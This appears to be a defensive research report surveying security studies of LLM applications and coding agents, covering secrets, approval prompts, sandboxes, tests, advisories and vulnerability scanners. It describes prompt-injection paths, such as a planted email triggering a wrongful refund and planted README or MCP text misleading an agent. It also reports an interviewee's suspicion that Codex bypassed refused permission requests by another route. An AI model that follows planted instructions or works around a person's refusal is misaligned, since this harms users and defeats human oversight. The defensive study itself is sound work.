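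The scanner also missed some leaks. The researchers examined 100 high-risk applications that it had not flagged and found two more, which they regard as a low error rate. But about 30,000 unflagged applications both used secrets and wrote logs. If 2% of those leaked a secret, the scanner would have missed about 600 cases, more than three times as many as it probably found. The true number may well be lower, because the 100 came from a group that the researchers considered especially risky.

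Conversations can leak in the same way. The scanner identified 9,372 applications that seemed to log what users typed, including 5,755 that logged prompts to an LLM, 62 that logged medical information and 138 that logged credentials. Gu and colleagues don't report an error rate for these results. They used an LLM to sort the applications by variable names and the labels on input boxes, so the categories describe what an application asked for, which may differ from what its users entered. Printing every prompt is a normal way to debug an application on a laptop. If the developer forgets to remove the logging code before publishing the application, strangers may be able to read what its users type.

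### Model servers without a login

The programs that run models can also be exposed. Ollama was the most common program for running models locally in the sample, supported by 38 of the 89 applications. It accepts requests from other programs over a network and by default does not require a login. This is convenient when the chat application and the model are on the same laptop, but risky when Ollama accepts connections from the internet.

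Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used a search engine for internet-connected machines to find 320,102 public services running any of 15 AI-related tools. Almost half were Ollama servers. The researchers sent requests to a sample of each tool's services without logging in. Of the 384 Ollama servers sampled, 309 (80%) answered at least some of the requests, and 220 responded to requests to generate text, so a stranger could use their computing power for free.

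Only two of 381 services running Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with Ollama, answered such requests. This may be because Open WebUI has stricter access controls, but Hou and colleagues note that some tools may expose only their web page and not the functions behind it. The contrast suggests that default settings matter, but it doesn't prove that they caused the whole difference.

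The 80% also applies only to Ollama servers that the search engine could find, which excludes those running privately on laptops. There are also fewer careless owners than services. In one case, 6,206 services under a single domain ran from two internet addresses. A login on the chat interface gives little protection if the Ollama server behind it accepts connections from the internet, because a stranger can skip the interface and send requests straight to the model.

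## Tool limits, approval and security tests in open-source agents

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' survey of 89 applications covered logins and keys, but not what the model could do in a running application. What the model can do matters more for agents, which can run commands, change files and act through other services. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, searched 157 open-source agent projects for limits on such actions and tests of those limits.

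### What the reviewers recorded

The researchers searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent", "coding agent" and "browser agent", and kept projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026. Each project also had to connect to an LLM and let the model take actions beyond replying, such as editing a file. Almost half of the projects (72) are agents that write or maintain software. Another 31 are personal assistants, and 19 operate a browser or a computer. A customer-service agent like the shop's would be unusual in this group.

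For each project, the reviewers filled in four layers of information:

| Layer | What it covers | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Execution surfaces | Where people can start the agent and where it can act | The inbox and the refund tool |
| Safeguards | Controls that authorise, restrict or monitor actions | The €100 maximum |
| Testing artifacts | Tests, benchmarks and simulated attacks | A test that sends the attacker's email |
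| Risk scenarios | Chains of events that could end in a sensitive action | Text in an email leads to a payment |

The reviewers had to support each label with evidence from the repository, such as code, a setting or a test. A label means that a mechanism is visible, whether or not it works. The shop's €100 maximum would count as a safeguard even if a bug made the refund tool ignore it. A hosting company's sandbox would not count if the repository contained no sign of it.

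The labels also depend on the reviewers' judgement. They developed the categories as they went along and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not measure how often two people would independently choose the same label. They found evidence with the help of automated searches and an LLM, then checked it by hand. These checks can remove false finds but not recover what the search missed, so the counts may leave out some controls.

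### Approval is more common than a sandbox

In 148 of the 157 projects, the model can run commands on the host computer. Dai and colleagues found these controls in them:

| Control | Projects with it | Projects without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation | 137 (93%) | 11 |
| Sandboxing or isolation | 103 (70%) | 45 |
| Permission rules | 98 (66%) | 50 |
| Hiding or restricting secrets | 94 (64%) | 54 |

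Of the 148 projects, 103 have a visible sandbox. The other 45 are the most worrying, because without a sandbox a command typically has the same access as the person who started the agent. A command triggered by a planted instruction could then read that person's documents and saved passwords. At least 34 of the 45 have some form of approval or authorisation, since only 11 of the 148 projects lack it. In those 34, a person's decision may be the main safeguard against harmful commands.

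The table does not show how many projects combine approval, a sandbox and permission rules. If no project lacks more than one of these controls, 106 projects lack one and 42 (28%) have all three. If the projects lacking each control overlap as much as possible, 98 (66%) have all three. The true number is between these two.

The 93% for approval also includes controls other than a person confirming an action. Dai and colleagues count Gemini CLI, which asks its user to confirm certain actions, but also Cherry Studio, which requires other programs to present a token before they use sensitive parts of its local interface. The token shows that a program may connect, but no one checks whether a particular command makes sense. The share of projects in which a person approves commands is therefore probably below 93%.

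The sandbox figures also call for caution. Dai and colleagues report a sandbox in 103 of the 148 projects that run commands, 107 of the 153 that access files, and 107 of the 155 that handle credentials. These figures are so similar that the reviewers seem to have counted a sandbox anywhere in a project, without confirming that it covered each of these dangers. If so, a project that runs Python code in a sandbox but shell commands outside it might still count as having a sandbox for commands.

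### Several routes to the same power

One control may not be enough when an agent can act in several ways. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can use a shell, file tools, a browser, web requests and MCP servers. Suppose a user wants to confirm every deletion, but the agent asks only before deleting files through the shell. If an MCP server the user has added also offers a tool that deletes files, the agent can delete a file with that tool without asking.

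Dai and colleagues use Gemini CLI as an example of what a reviewer should check, and do not report that it has this flaw. They found overlapping routes in 152 of the 157 projects, so overlap is normal in agents and is not in itself a sign of carelessness. The danger comes from controls that cover only some of the routes.

Changing modes can give an agent another way to reach an action. OpenAI's Codex has several modes for running shell commands, and an action that a person checks in an interactive session may also be available in an automatic one. Dai and colleagues found 123 projects where this might be possible. They also report that HexStrike AI has an interface that can reach the computer's shell without a login, and they found no sandbox in the project. They say such cases need review, and they did not attack the programs to confirm them.

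They recommend attaching each control to the action or asset it protects instead of to one interface. In the shop, the check on who owns an order belongs inside the refund tool. A developer who puts it in the code that reads emails will have to remember to add it again if the shop introduces a chat window or a program that processes refunds overnight.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four OpenClaw-type agents and found that all of them enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. An attacker who gains control of the input-processing code may therefore be able to bypass the file check.

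### Many tests, but few against prompt injection

Most of the 157 projects have tests, but few test what happens when somebody tries to manipulate the model.

| Type of test | Projects, of 157 |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red teaming | 78 (50%) |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 (5%) |

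Conventional tests check that ordinary functions work correctly. For instance, the coding agent OpenHands has tests for how it cleans up old sandboxes. These tests are useful, but they don't check whether a command can escape a running sandbox.

The security tests are more relevant to protecting an agent under attack. Browser Use, which lets a model operate a web browser, tests that forbidden sites stay blocked, that login text inside a web address can't be used to bypass the block, and that the program removes password fields from the model's input. Such tests can protect against prompt injection even if developers wrote them without it in mind, because a blocked site should stay blocked whatever led the model to request it. The 5% therefore understates the share of projects that test something that would help.

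It may also overstate how many projects have tested an agent's resistance to an attack. One of the eight projects, oh-my-claudecode, checks that the instructions for its helper agents keep a fixed order and that the program rejects file paths containing suspicious characters. These are sensible checks on ordinary code, but they do not show how the model will respond to a persuasive lie in a file that the program accepts.

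### A study that counted tests instead of projects

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with similar findings, collected almost 127,000 test functions from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications that use such frameworks, all found through Python code. A test function is a small piece of code that sets up a situation, runs part of the program and checks the result. The researchers read a sample of 377 test functions from the frameworks and 382 from the applications.

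| Part of the agent under test | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and supporting code, such as parsers and databases | 112 of 377 (30%) | 149 of 382 (39%) |
| The model and its planning | 18 of 377 (5%) | 19 of 382 (5%) |
| Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |

Hasan and colleagues call the lack of prompt tests a critical blind spot, because a provider can update a model and change how it responds to an old prompt. If a shop relies on its system prompt to prevent wrongful refunds, an update might weaken its only defence without anyone noticing. The emphasis on testing ordinary code is more helpful for limits such as a refund maximum, which are easy to test.

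The study does not show how many developers test such a limit, because it groups guardrails and access checks with timeouts and rate limits. This group was among the four most tested in both samples, but a test that slow requests time out does not show whether an agent can issue a wrongful refund.

The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Dai and colleagues count projects and Hasan and colleagues count test functions. A project with one prompt-injection test among 2,000 others counts fully in Dai and colleagues' 5%, but would hardly affect a percentage of test functions. Large projects also dominate Hasan and colleagues' sample. Ten applications contain about 70% of the test functions, and the researchers sampled each project in proportion to its size, so roughly 267 of the 382 sampled functions came from those ten.

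In the last step of selecting applications, Hasan and colleagues removed 705 of 1,144 active projects (62%) because they had fewer than two test files. In Dai and colleagues' collection, only 13% of projects lacked conventional tests. Part of the gap must come from the method, because Hasan and colleagues recognised only Python test files with a standard form of name. But they set no minimum number of stars for applications, so their starting list probably included many more little-known projects. Popular agents may well be better tested than little-known ones.

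### How much the tests would catch

A project can have thousands of tests that miss code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides what to run. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traced this code in ten popular agents, including OpenClaw, OpenHands and Browser Use, and found that the projects' own tests ran 44% of its lines on average. The figure ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent.

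A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, so the researchers also used mutation testing, in which a program makes small deliberate changes to the code and reruns the tests. In the shop, such a change might turn "reject a refund above €100" into "reject a refund below €100". If all the tests still pass, they have missed the change. On average, the agents' tests detected only 34% of the changes.

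These averages cover all code that handles model output, most of which serves purposes other than security. Xiong and colleagues found that tests generally covered checks on tool actions and policies better than less predictable code, such as the code that coordinates several agents. Most of these projects are lightly tested throughout, and developers do not seem to have neglected the code around the model in particular. Tests covered 41% of the decision branches there, compared with 37% in the projects as a whole. Line coverage was slightly lower around the model, at 44% compared with 49%.

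Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. The missing tests would therefore have found real mistakes, but the tool looked for bugs of every kind, so it is unclear from these numbers how many were security flaws.

### What a good boundary test checks

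A boundary test checks that an action cannot cross a limit. For the wrongful refund, a weak test would send the attacker's email to the assistant and check whether the reply contains a refusal. The assistant might already have made the payment by the time it refuses, or it might refuse this email but make the payment when the request is worded differently.

A better test starts with a realistic shop, where the other customer's order exists and the shop has received enough money for it to allow a €900 refund. Otherwise the payment system may reject the refund because it can't find the order, and the test will pass even though nobody has written an ownership check. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build and test agents, also warns that the starting state changes what a prompt-injection test establishes. It advises stating what an attacker can change.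 In this test, the attacker can change the email's text and the sender's address, but not the system prompt or the order records.

The test can then replace the model with a few lines of code that always request the €900 refund. This shows whether the refund tool refuses when the model has already been fooled. The test should check in the payment records that no money moved. A second test should confirm that an honest customer still gets €30 for a broken kettle, because a tool that refuses every refund would also pass the first test.

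Finally, the developer should remove the ownership check and confirm that the test now fails. Dai and colleagues recommend that every route to a powerful action have a test that fails when someone removes a required approval, sandbox or other control. If the shop can issue refunds from emails, a chat window and an overnight program, the developer should try the €900 refund through all three.

The boundary test is cheap enough to run after every code change, but it does not measure how easily a malicious email can manipulate the real model. To measure that, the shop would have to send many different attacks to the complete assistant and repeat them, since the model may respond differently each time. Such tests cost more, and their results are less certain.

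### Only 45 paths from untrusted content to action

Dai and colleagues' risk scenarios included paths by which untrusted text, such as a web page, file or tool result, could influence a later action, as in indirect prompt injection. They found such paths in 45 of the 157 projects (29%), compared with 131 projects that had paths from the model to a process on the computer.

The number could be low because the other 112 projects are well designed. Some might follow the dual-LLM pattern. Ordinary safeguards can't explain the low number, because the reviewers recorded a path even if a control restricted it. Of the 45 projects with such a path, 39 had some form of approval or authorisation.

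The study's figures make narrow coding by the researchers a more likely explanation. Of the 157 projects, 119 let the model operate a browser and 148 let it run commands, so at least 110 allow both (119 + 148 − 157). Some of these may keep browsing and commands safely apart, but probably not most, given how little protection against injection the researchers found elsewhere. Coding agents also read files that strangers may have written, even without a browser.

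Dai and colleagues report that 97.8% of the affected projects lacked prompt-injection or adversarial tests. They do not give the counts behind this percentage, but 44 of 45 rounds to 97.8%. If that is the calculation, only one of the eight projects with such tests is among the 45. It is probably oh-my-claudecode, which the paper uses as an example of both the tests and a path from untrusted content to an action. The other seven would then count as having no such path, although their developers had written tests for this sort of attack.

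The figure of 45 is therefore best read as the number of projects in which the reviewers clearly noted this path. A more useful count would include every project in which the model can read an outsider's text and then, in the same session, call a tool that changes something. That count would almost certainly be well above 45.

### Written instructions to coding agents

Many developers also give coding agents written rules. A repository may contain an instruction file, which the agent reads before it starts work, or "skills", which describe how to carry out particular tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preliminary investigation by Treude and colleagues found developers using such files to state requirements for privacy, fairness and accountability. It also cites research by Gao and colleagues, which found that developers often copy skills from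 one another and adapt the practical steps, but leave the rules about behaviour largely unchanged.

The number of files that mention security is an imperfect measure of how careful developers are. A developer who copies a skill may never have read the warning in it. A project whose settings block access to passwords has less need to tell the agent not to read them, so the absence of that instruction may be a good sign.

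Pirch and colleagues point out that a rule in such a file, like a rule in a system prompt, is only a request to the model. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of respondents said they set limits on agents in advance, for example through configuration or skills. That figure includes both such requests and limits that a program enforces.

### How developers answer permission requests

If an agent has no sandbox, safety depends heavily on the person who approves its actions. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. The participants were using agents to write software, so their answers describe their behavior as users rather than the controls they build into their own products. They should still be better able than most users to understand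 what a command will do.

When asked how they handled requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default (more than one answer was allowed). In another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. Some of them must therefore think they can do this without reading each request carefully, or else they were describing what they would like to do.

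About three-quarters of participants (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access. More than half said they would never let an agent see sensitive data (61.7%) or act as the computer's administrator (56.1%). This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, though read-only access can still lead to a data leak.

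A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher because the figure is self-reported. One interviewee found reading and approving each request "exhausting", and another said that constant prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and not reading anything the agent produced.

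Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Users may be approving out of habit, but the figure doesn't prove this. If 95% of requests were harmless and useful, a perfectly careful person would approve 95% of them. To judge approval as a defence, we need to know how often people refuse the requests they should refuse.

### An experiment with requests that people should refuse

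*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading the user's bank transactions, buying a lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

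Yan compared three designs. In the first, a person approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight of the 18, and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. In the third, people set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each category of action, which were spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

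| Design | People | Prompts per person | Excessive actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The results reasonably support requiring approval for every action. Without an approval prompt, all 238 excessive actions would have gone ahead. People stopped 142 of them while still allowing 94% of the necessary actions, and took about eight seconds per decision.

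They also approved 96 actions that nobody had asked for. The most common by far was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. The call may have seemed helpful, and Yan acknowledges that an action outside the task can still match what a person wants. Excluding the airport call, people approved 66 of 204 excessive actions (32%), which is still a poor result for a shop that relies on approval to prevent theft.

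An attacker can also try again. If a clerk had a 40% chance of approving each wrongful refund, independent of earlier requests, five attempts would give the attacker a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵). A real clerk would probably become suspicious after the second strange request, and a €900 refund for a stranger looks odder than a lounge pass. But the experiment had no attacker, and someone who wanted the refund would try to make the request look routine.

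The rules did worse largely because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and later approved most of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, only 15 did so automatically. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private data, though that choice would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones. "Ask" must have seemed prudent, since they couldn't know what would come up that day.

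The reason these people approved more often when asked is less clear. Yan assigned some of them to this group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. The prompts also came only from categories where people had chosen "ask", so the groups were not making quite the same set of decisions. The gap between rules and approving every action was about 20 percentage points after adjustment and was statistically significant, but the gap between rules and model review was no longer significant under a stricter test.

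In the experiment, people who saw 10 prompts were no stricter than people who saw 18, which gives little support to asking less often, a common remedy for careless approval. But the whole session took about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or files were at stake. The experiment can't show what happens to a developer's attention after months of similar prompts. Salerno and colleagues' interviews are more informative about that.

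### What approval can add

A person can recognise a bad action that no rule forbids. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project. The agent changed others too. It had stayed within its permissions, and a sandbox around the workspace would have allowed the changes. Someone who saw the file names before approving the changes might have stopped them.

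Refusing an action does not always stop an agent either. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work in a different way. The interviewee suspected that Codex had got around the refusal, but could not tell. Codex may have found a harmless alternative, or it may have done what the interviewee had refused by other means, like the MCP tool that deletes files after the user has refused a shell command. Salerno and colleagues want agents to let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

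In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) report that current products make this difficult. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The products mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic model review that users had little control over. The Claude chatbot, for instance, created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings and could open Gmail in that browser. The companies may have changed these products since.

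Michael and Roesner favour fixed rules that ordinary code enforces. Of the 21 proposals, 12 enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement, 12 try to spare users the work of writing detailed rules, and 11 give the rules a formal basis so that their meaning is exact. No proposal fully achieves all three. Someone has to decide what an agent may do, and specifying this more exactly takes more work.

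For an application with a narrow purpose, much of that work is manageable. Once the refund tool checks ownership and price, small refunds need no approval, and the clerk reviews only unusual cases, such as the return of a €400 coffee machine. The approval screen should show the shop's records as well as the assistant's summary. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts also show whether an action can be undone. A clerk has good reason to take longer over a bank transfer than over a store credit that the shop can cancel.

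The developer must also choose the right person to ask for approval. Most research on permissions assumes that the user is the one to protect, which is usually true for coding agents. Michael and Roesner note that a customer-service agent is different, because its users have conflicting interests and some may want to misuse it. If the shop's assistant asked the email's sender to confirm the €900 refund, the sender, who is the attacker, would approve it.

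## Security advisories and code scans

A repository's tests and safeguards show what its developers thought to protect. Their mistakes are easier to see in security advisories (published records of flaws in software packages) and in the results of scanners that search code for unsafe uses of a model's output.

### Choosing 100 advisories

GitHub keeps a public database of security advisories. Each one names the affected package, rates the severity and usually gives one or more CWE numbers for the type of coding weakness. Shifat and colleagues searched for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" in the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, and found 295 advisories. Advisories have no field showing whether an LLM is involved, so the researchers sorted all 133 affected packages by hand.

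| Kind of package | Packages | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Built around an LLM, such as LangChain or Ollama | 84 | 226 |
| Often used with LLMs but useful without them, such as the workflow tool n8n | 16 | 34 |
| Unrelated to LLMs | 33 | 35 |

The researchers discarded the 35 advisories for unrelated packages and drew 100 at random from the remaining 260. Of these, 92 were for packages built around an LLM. Two researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more categories of the 2025 OWASP list and settled disagreements by discussion.

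Before the discussion, the two labelers' agreement was 0.76 by Cohen's kappa and 0.95 by Gwet's AC1. Both measures correct for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap is probably because kappa tends to fall when one answer is much more common than the other, and most of the ten categories don't apply to any given advisory. Either score is high enough to make the labels usable, although two people who follow the same guidelines can make the same mistake.

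### Familiar coding mistakes

The most common weakness in the 295 advisories, appearing 24 times, was code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as part of its own code. Command injection, in which the attacker's text becomes part of a command to another program, appeared 22 times, and a narrower type aimed at the operating system appeared 19 times. Unsafe deserialisation, the problem with loading untrusted model files, appeared 22 times.

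These four types of weakness appear in at most 87 of the 295 advisories (29%), so Shifat and colleagues overstate a little when they describe them as dominant. The advisories also contain 95 other types, including cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's script.

The OWASP labels give a different picture of the 100 advisories in the sample:

| OWASP category | Advisories, of 100 |
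|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The figure of 44 for supply chain is hard to interpret. Every advisory in the database concerns a package that other software may depend on, so the label could fit almost all of them. The researchers applied it to flaws as different as missing logins, command injection and unsafe deserialisation. An application developer can learn from the label that packages should be kept up to date, but can learn little about what went wrong in them.

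The figure for prompt injection is clearer but imprecise, because the sample is small. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate which true shares are compatible with a sample, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.18, n = 100, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is roughly 12% to 27%. For the 260 advisories alone, the range is slightly narrower, about 13% to 25%, because the sample includes 100 of them. The same formula gives 13% to 29% for excessive agency, so the sample can't show which of the two is more common. The formula also doesn't account for mistakes in the labels.

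Thirty-seven advisories received several labels. Of the 18 with prompt injection, 13 also had improper output handling or excessive agency, and seven had both. In one of them, an attacker's prompt influenced a tool call's arguments, which the application passed to a function that ran commands without checking them properly. The wrongful refund followed the same sequence.

The ten categories don't cover every advisory. The 37 advisories must account for at least 81 of the 136 labels, since seven of them had at least three each. That leaves at most 55 labels for the other 63 advisories, so at least eight of those apparently fit no category.

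### One flaw in spacy-llm

Shifat and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two classifications with a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects LLMs to the text-analysis library spaCy. An application can build prompts from templates, which are text with gaps for the program to fill in. Template software can often evaluate small expressions inside the gaps, so unless the developer restricts it, an attacker who can change the template may be able to run code on the computer.

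A copy of GitHub's advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h* (2025), confirms that version 0.7.2 had this flaw and version 0.7.3 fixed it. The advisory classifies the flaw as code injection and unsafe handling of text by a template engine. Web developers have made the same mistake when building pages that don't involve an LLM.

Whether an attacker can reach the flaw through the model depends on how an application uses the package. Suppose the shop's assistant reads customers' emails and writes new prompt templates based on them. An instruction planted in an email could make the model put a malicious expression into a template, and the old flaw would let that expression run. A developer who thought only about code injection might stop strangers from editing the templates but still let the model edit them after reading a stranger's email.

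The advisory doesn't mention a model. An attacker who can edit the template directly doesn't need one, because the malicious code can run while the program fills in the template, before the model receives the prompt. The example shows how an LLM can give attackers another way to exploit an old flaw, but not that anyone has done so.

Sources also differ on the flaw's severity. GitHub rated it high, while *CVE-2025-25362* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it critical, at 9.8 out of 10.

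### Old weaknesses, new routes

Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of coding weakness specific to LLMs. Their data support this, but their method made this result likely. People who write advisories choose CWE numbers from an existing list and tend to name the coding mistake that allows the harm, so the labels could be familiar even if attackers were reaching these mistakes in a new way.

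The labels in some recent CVE records obscure the type of attack. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) list 12 CVE records that resulted from their scans of coding agents. In three of these, text planted in a code comment, a README file or a reply from an MCP server misled the agent Roo-Code. All three are indirect prompt injection, but the official records classify them as code injection. Another two describe nearly the same attack, in which a malicious coding standard leads an agent to write unsafe database queries, but one is filed under SQL injection and the other under code injection.

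Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers checked whether an attack on each one needed the model to do something, such as write code or choose a tool, and found only 41 (1.4%) where it did. They did not count cases with too little evidence, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

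This 1.4% is consistent with the 18% for prompt injection. Ma and colleagues counted every vulnerability in a broad collection of AI components, most of them unrelated to what an LLM does, and they required the attack to depend on the model. Shifat and colleagues sampled mainly packages built around LLMs and asked which risks were present. Both studies suggest that most published flaws in this software are ordinary ones that an attacker can exploit without misleading a model.

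The 41 flaws were still unusually serious. Ma and colleagues found that 21 were rated critical, and that injection and execution weaknesses made up about two-thirds of them. This concentration suggests that adding a model to an application changes which familiar kinds of mistakes matter most, even if it creates no new kinds.

The traditional classification is usually enough for someone fixing a flaw. In the shop, the missing ownership check would count as an ordinary authorisation mistake, and adding the check would stop the €900 refund. But the classification doesn't show that a customer's email can control the refund tool, which is important to someone looking for flaws. Advisories would be more useful if they also recorded whether an attack needed the model's output and where the attacker's text entered the application.

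### How the scanners work

Suppose the shop's assistant has a tool that calculates partial refunds. The model writes an expression such as 30 * 0.5, and the tool passes it to eval, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. If an attacker's email causes the model to write a malicious command instead, the attacker may gain control of the server.

A scanner can look for this flaw without running the program. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMSmith, a tool that starts from dangerous functions such as eval and works back through the code that calls them. If it reaches a function that a developer would use to handle a user's question, it reports the full sequence of calls, or call chain. The researchers then try to exploit the chain with a prompt.

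This kind of scan is fast, but it can't reliably show whether an attacker controls what reaches eval. AgentFuzz, presented by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, runs the agent to check this. It uses an LLM to write a prompt that should make the agent use the tool containing the dangerous function. It then measures how close the prompt got, rewrites it and tries again. AgentFuzz reports a flaw only when a harmless piece of test code, such as an instruction to print a number, reaches the function.

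Agent Audit (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) scans a program without running it. It also checks for exposed keys and for problems in the files that connect an agent to MCP servers, such as access to far too many folders.

AgentLens, Lv and colleagues' scanner, combines both approaches. It maps an agent's components, their weaknesses and the defences between them, then uses an LLM to plan a conversation that might get past those defences. Each conversation can have up to five turns, so AgentLens can test attacks that need preparation, such as getting a coding agent to read a malicious README file before asking it to write code.

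The four studies tested different things, so the numbers of flaws below don't form a ranking:

| Scanner | Code tested | Confirmed flaws | False alarms | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | 20 | 7 of 51 call chains | Confirmed 17 flaws; 13 CVE numbers |
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents | 34, in 14 agents | None in 34 reports | 23 CVE numbers; some fixes still in progress |
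| Agent Audit | 22 test samples | Found 40 of 42 known flaws | 6 | None, since it was not a survey of projects |
| AgentLens | 5 coding agents | 44 | None after testing; 70 candidate paths | 12 CVE numbers |

A CVE number doesn't mean that the developers agreed with the report or fixed the flaw. The LLMSmith study has the clearest evidence of agreement because it reports how many flaws the developers confirmed. Its researchers also received a $1,350 reward. AgentFuzz's researchers contacted the developers of every affected agent, but some developers were still working on fixes when the paper was submitted. The published AgentLens results don't show how many of the 44 flaws the developers accepted or repaired.

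GitHub's advisories suggest that maintainers usually fix a flaw once it has an advisory. About 80% of the advisories Shifat and colleagues collected had a fix at the time of collection. But fixes can fail. The LLMSmith researchers bypassed one in LlamaIndex, a popular framework, by using another software package that the fix still allowed.

### Alerts that are not vulnerabilities

The scanner LLMSmith had a false-alarm rate of 13.7% in its own study. In the AgentFuzz study of 20 agents, it found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms, which made up 97% of its reports. Often the attacker couldn't control the text that reached the dangerous function, or LLMSmith had connected two functions that merely had similar names. In other cases the developer had added a check that LLMSmith didn't detect.

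Some of the difference probably comes from the code tested, because LLMSmith was designed for frameworks and the second test used complete agents. Researchers also have an interest in showing that their own tool beats an older one. Still, a developer who received 342 reports, only 10 of them real flaws, might reasonably stop reading before finding any.

Agent Audit's results changed in a similar way. On a benchmark from its own researchers, it found 40 of 42 flaws, while the general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11. More than half of the 42 involved exposed credentials or MCP settings, which Agent Audit was built to find. In Lv and colleagues' comparison on real agents, Agent Audit found three confirmed flaws in the coding agent Aider and none in Langflow, a tool for building LLM applications. It reported dummy keys in Langflow's test files as leaked credentials.

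The same comparison shows how much the number of flaws found depends on the scanner. AgentFuzz found three flaws in Langflow and none in Aider, while AgentLens found 11 in Langflow and eight in Aider.

Scanners also find only the types of flaw they look for. The four scanners above did not look for ways to exhaust an agent's computing resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* tested 20 popular agents for such flaws and found 36 across 16 of the agents.

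The largest numbers come from counting risky operations. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, scanned 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 places where code could do something sensitive, such as run a command, change a file or use the network. Only 12.9% had a visible safeguard nearby. The rest were not necessarily vulnerable, because agents need such operations to work and an outsider may be unable to control them. Cui reproduced 22 of these behaviours in detail. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards kept the other 20 from being vulnerabilities. The 22 are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 23,866 are dangerous, but they are a good reason not to quote that number as a count of flaws.

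### Missing and inadequate output checks

The confirmed flaws are the most direct evidence in code of how developers handle model output. Seventeen of the 20 flaws reported in LLMSmith could be triggered with a prompt. In 11 of these, the framework ran the model's code without checking it. In the other six, the framework had a sandbox or an earlier fix, but the researchers bypassed it. The remaining three flaws were triggered by a malicious file or a direct request to the program, so they don't show how developers handle model output.

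Some of these frameworks run code by design. A tool that answers questions about a spreadsheet, for example, may need the model to write a short program. An allowlist that permits only simple arithmetic would be too strict for such a tool, and isolation is a better defence. LLMSmith found no exploitable flaw in Auto-GPT, another framework it tested, because Auto-GPT ran the model's code in a separate container. Other researchers had previously found a way out of that container, though, so isolation also needs testing.

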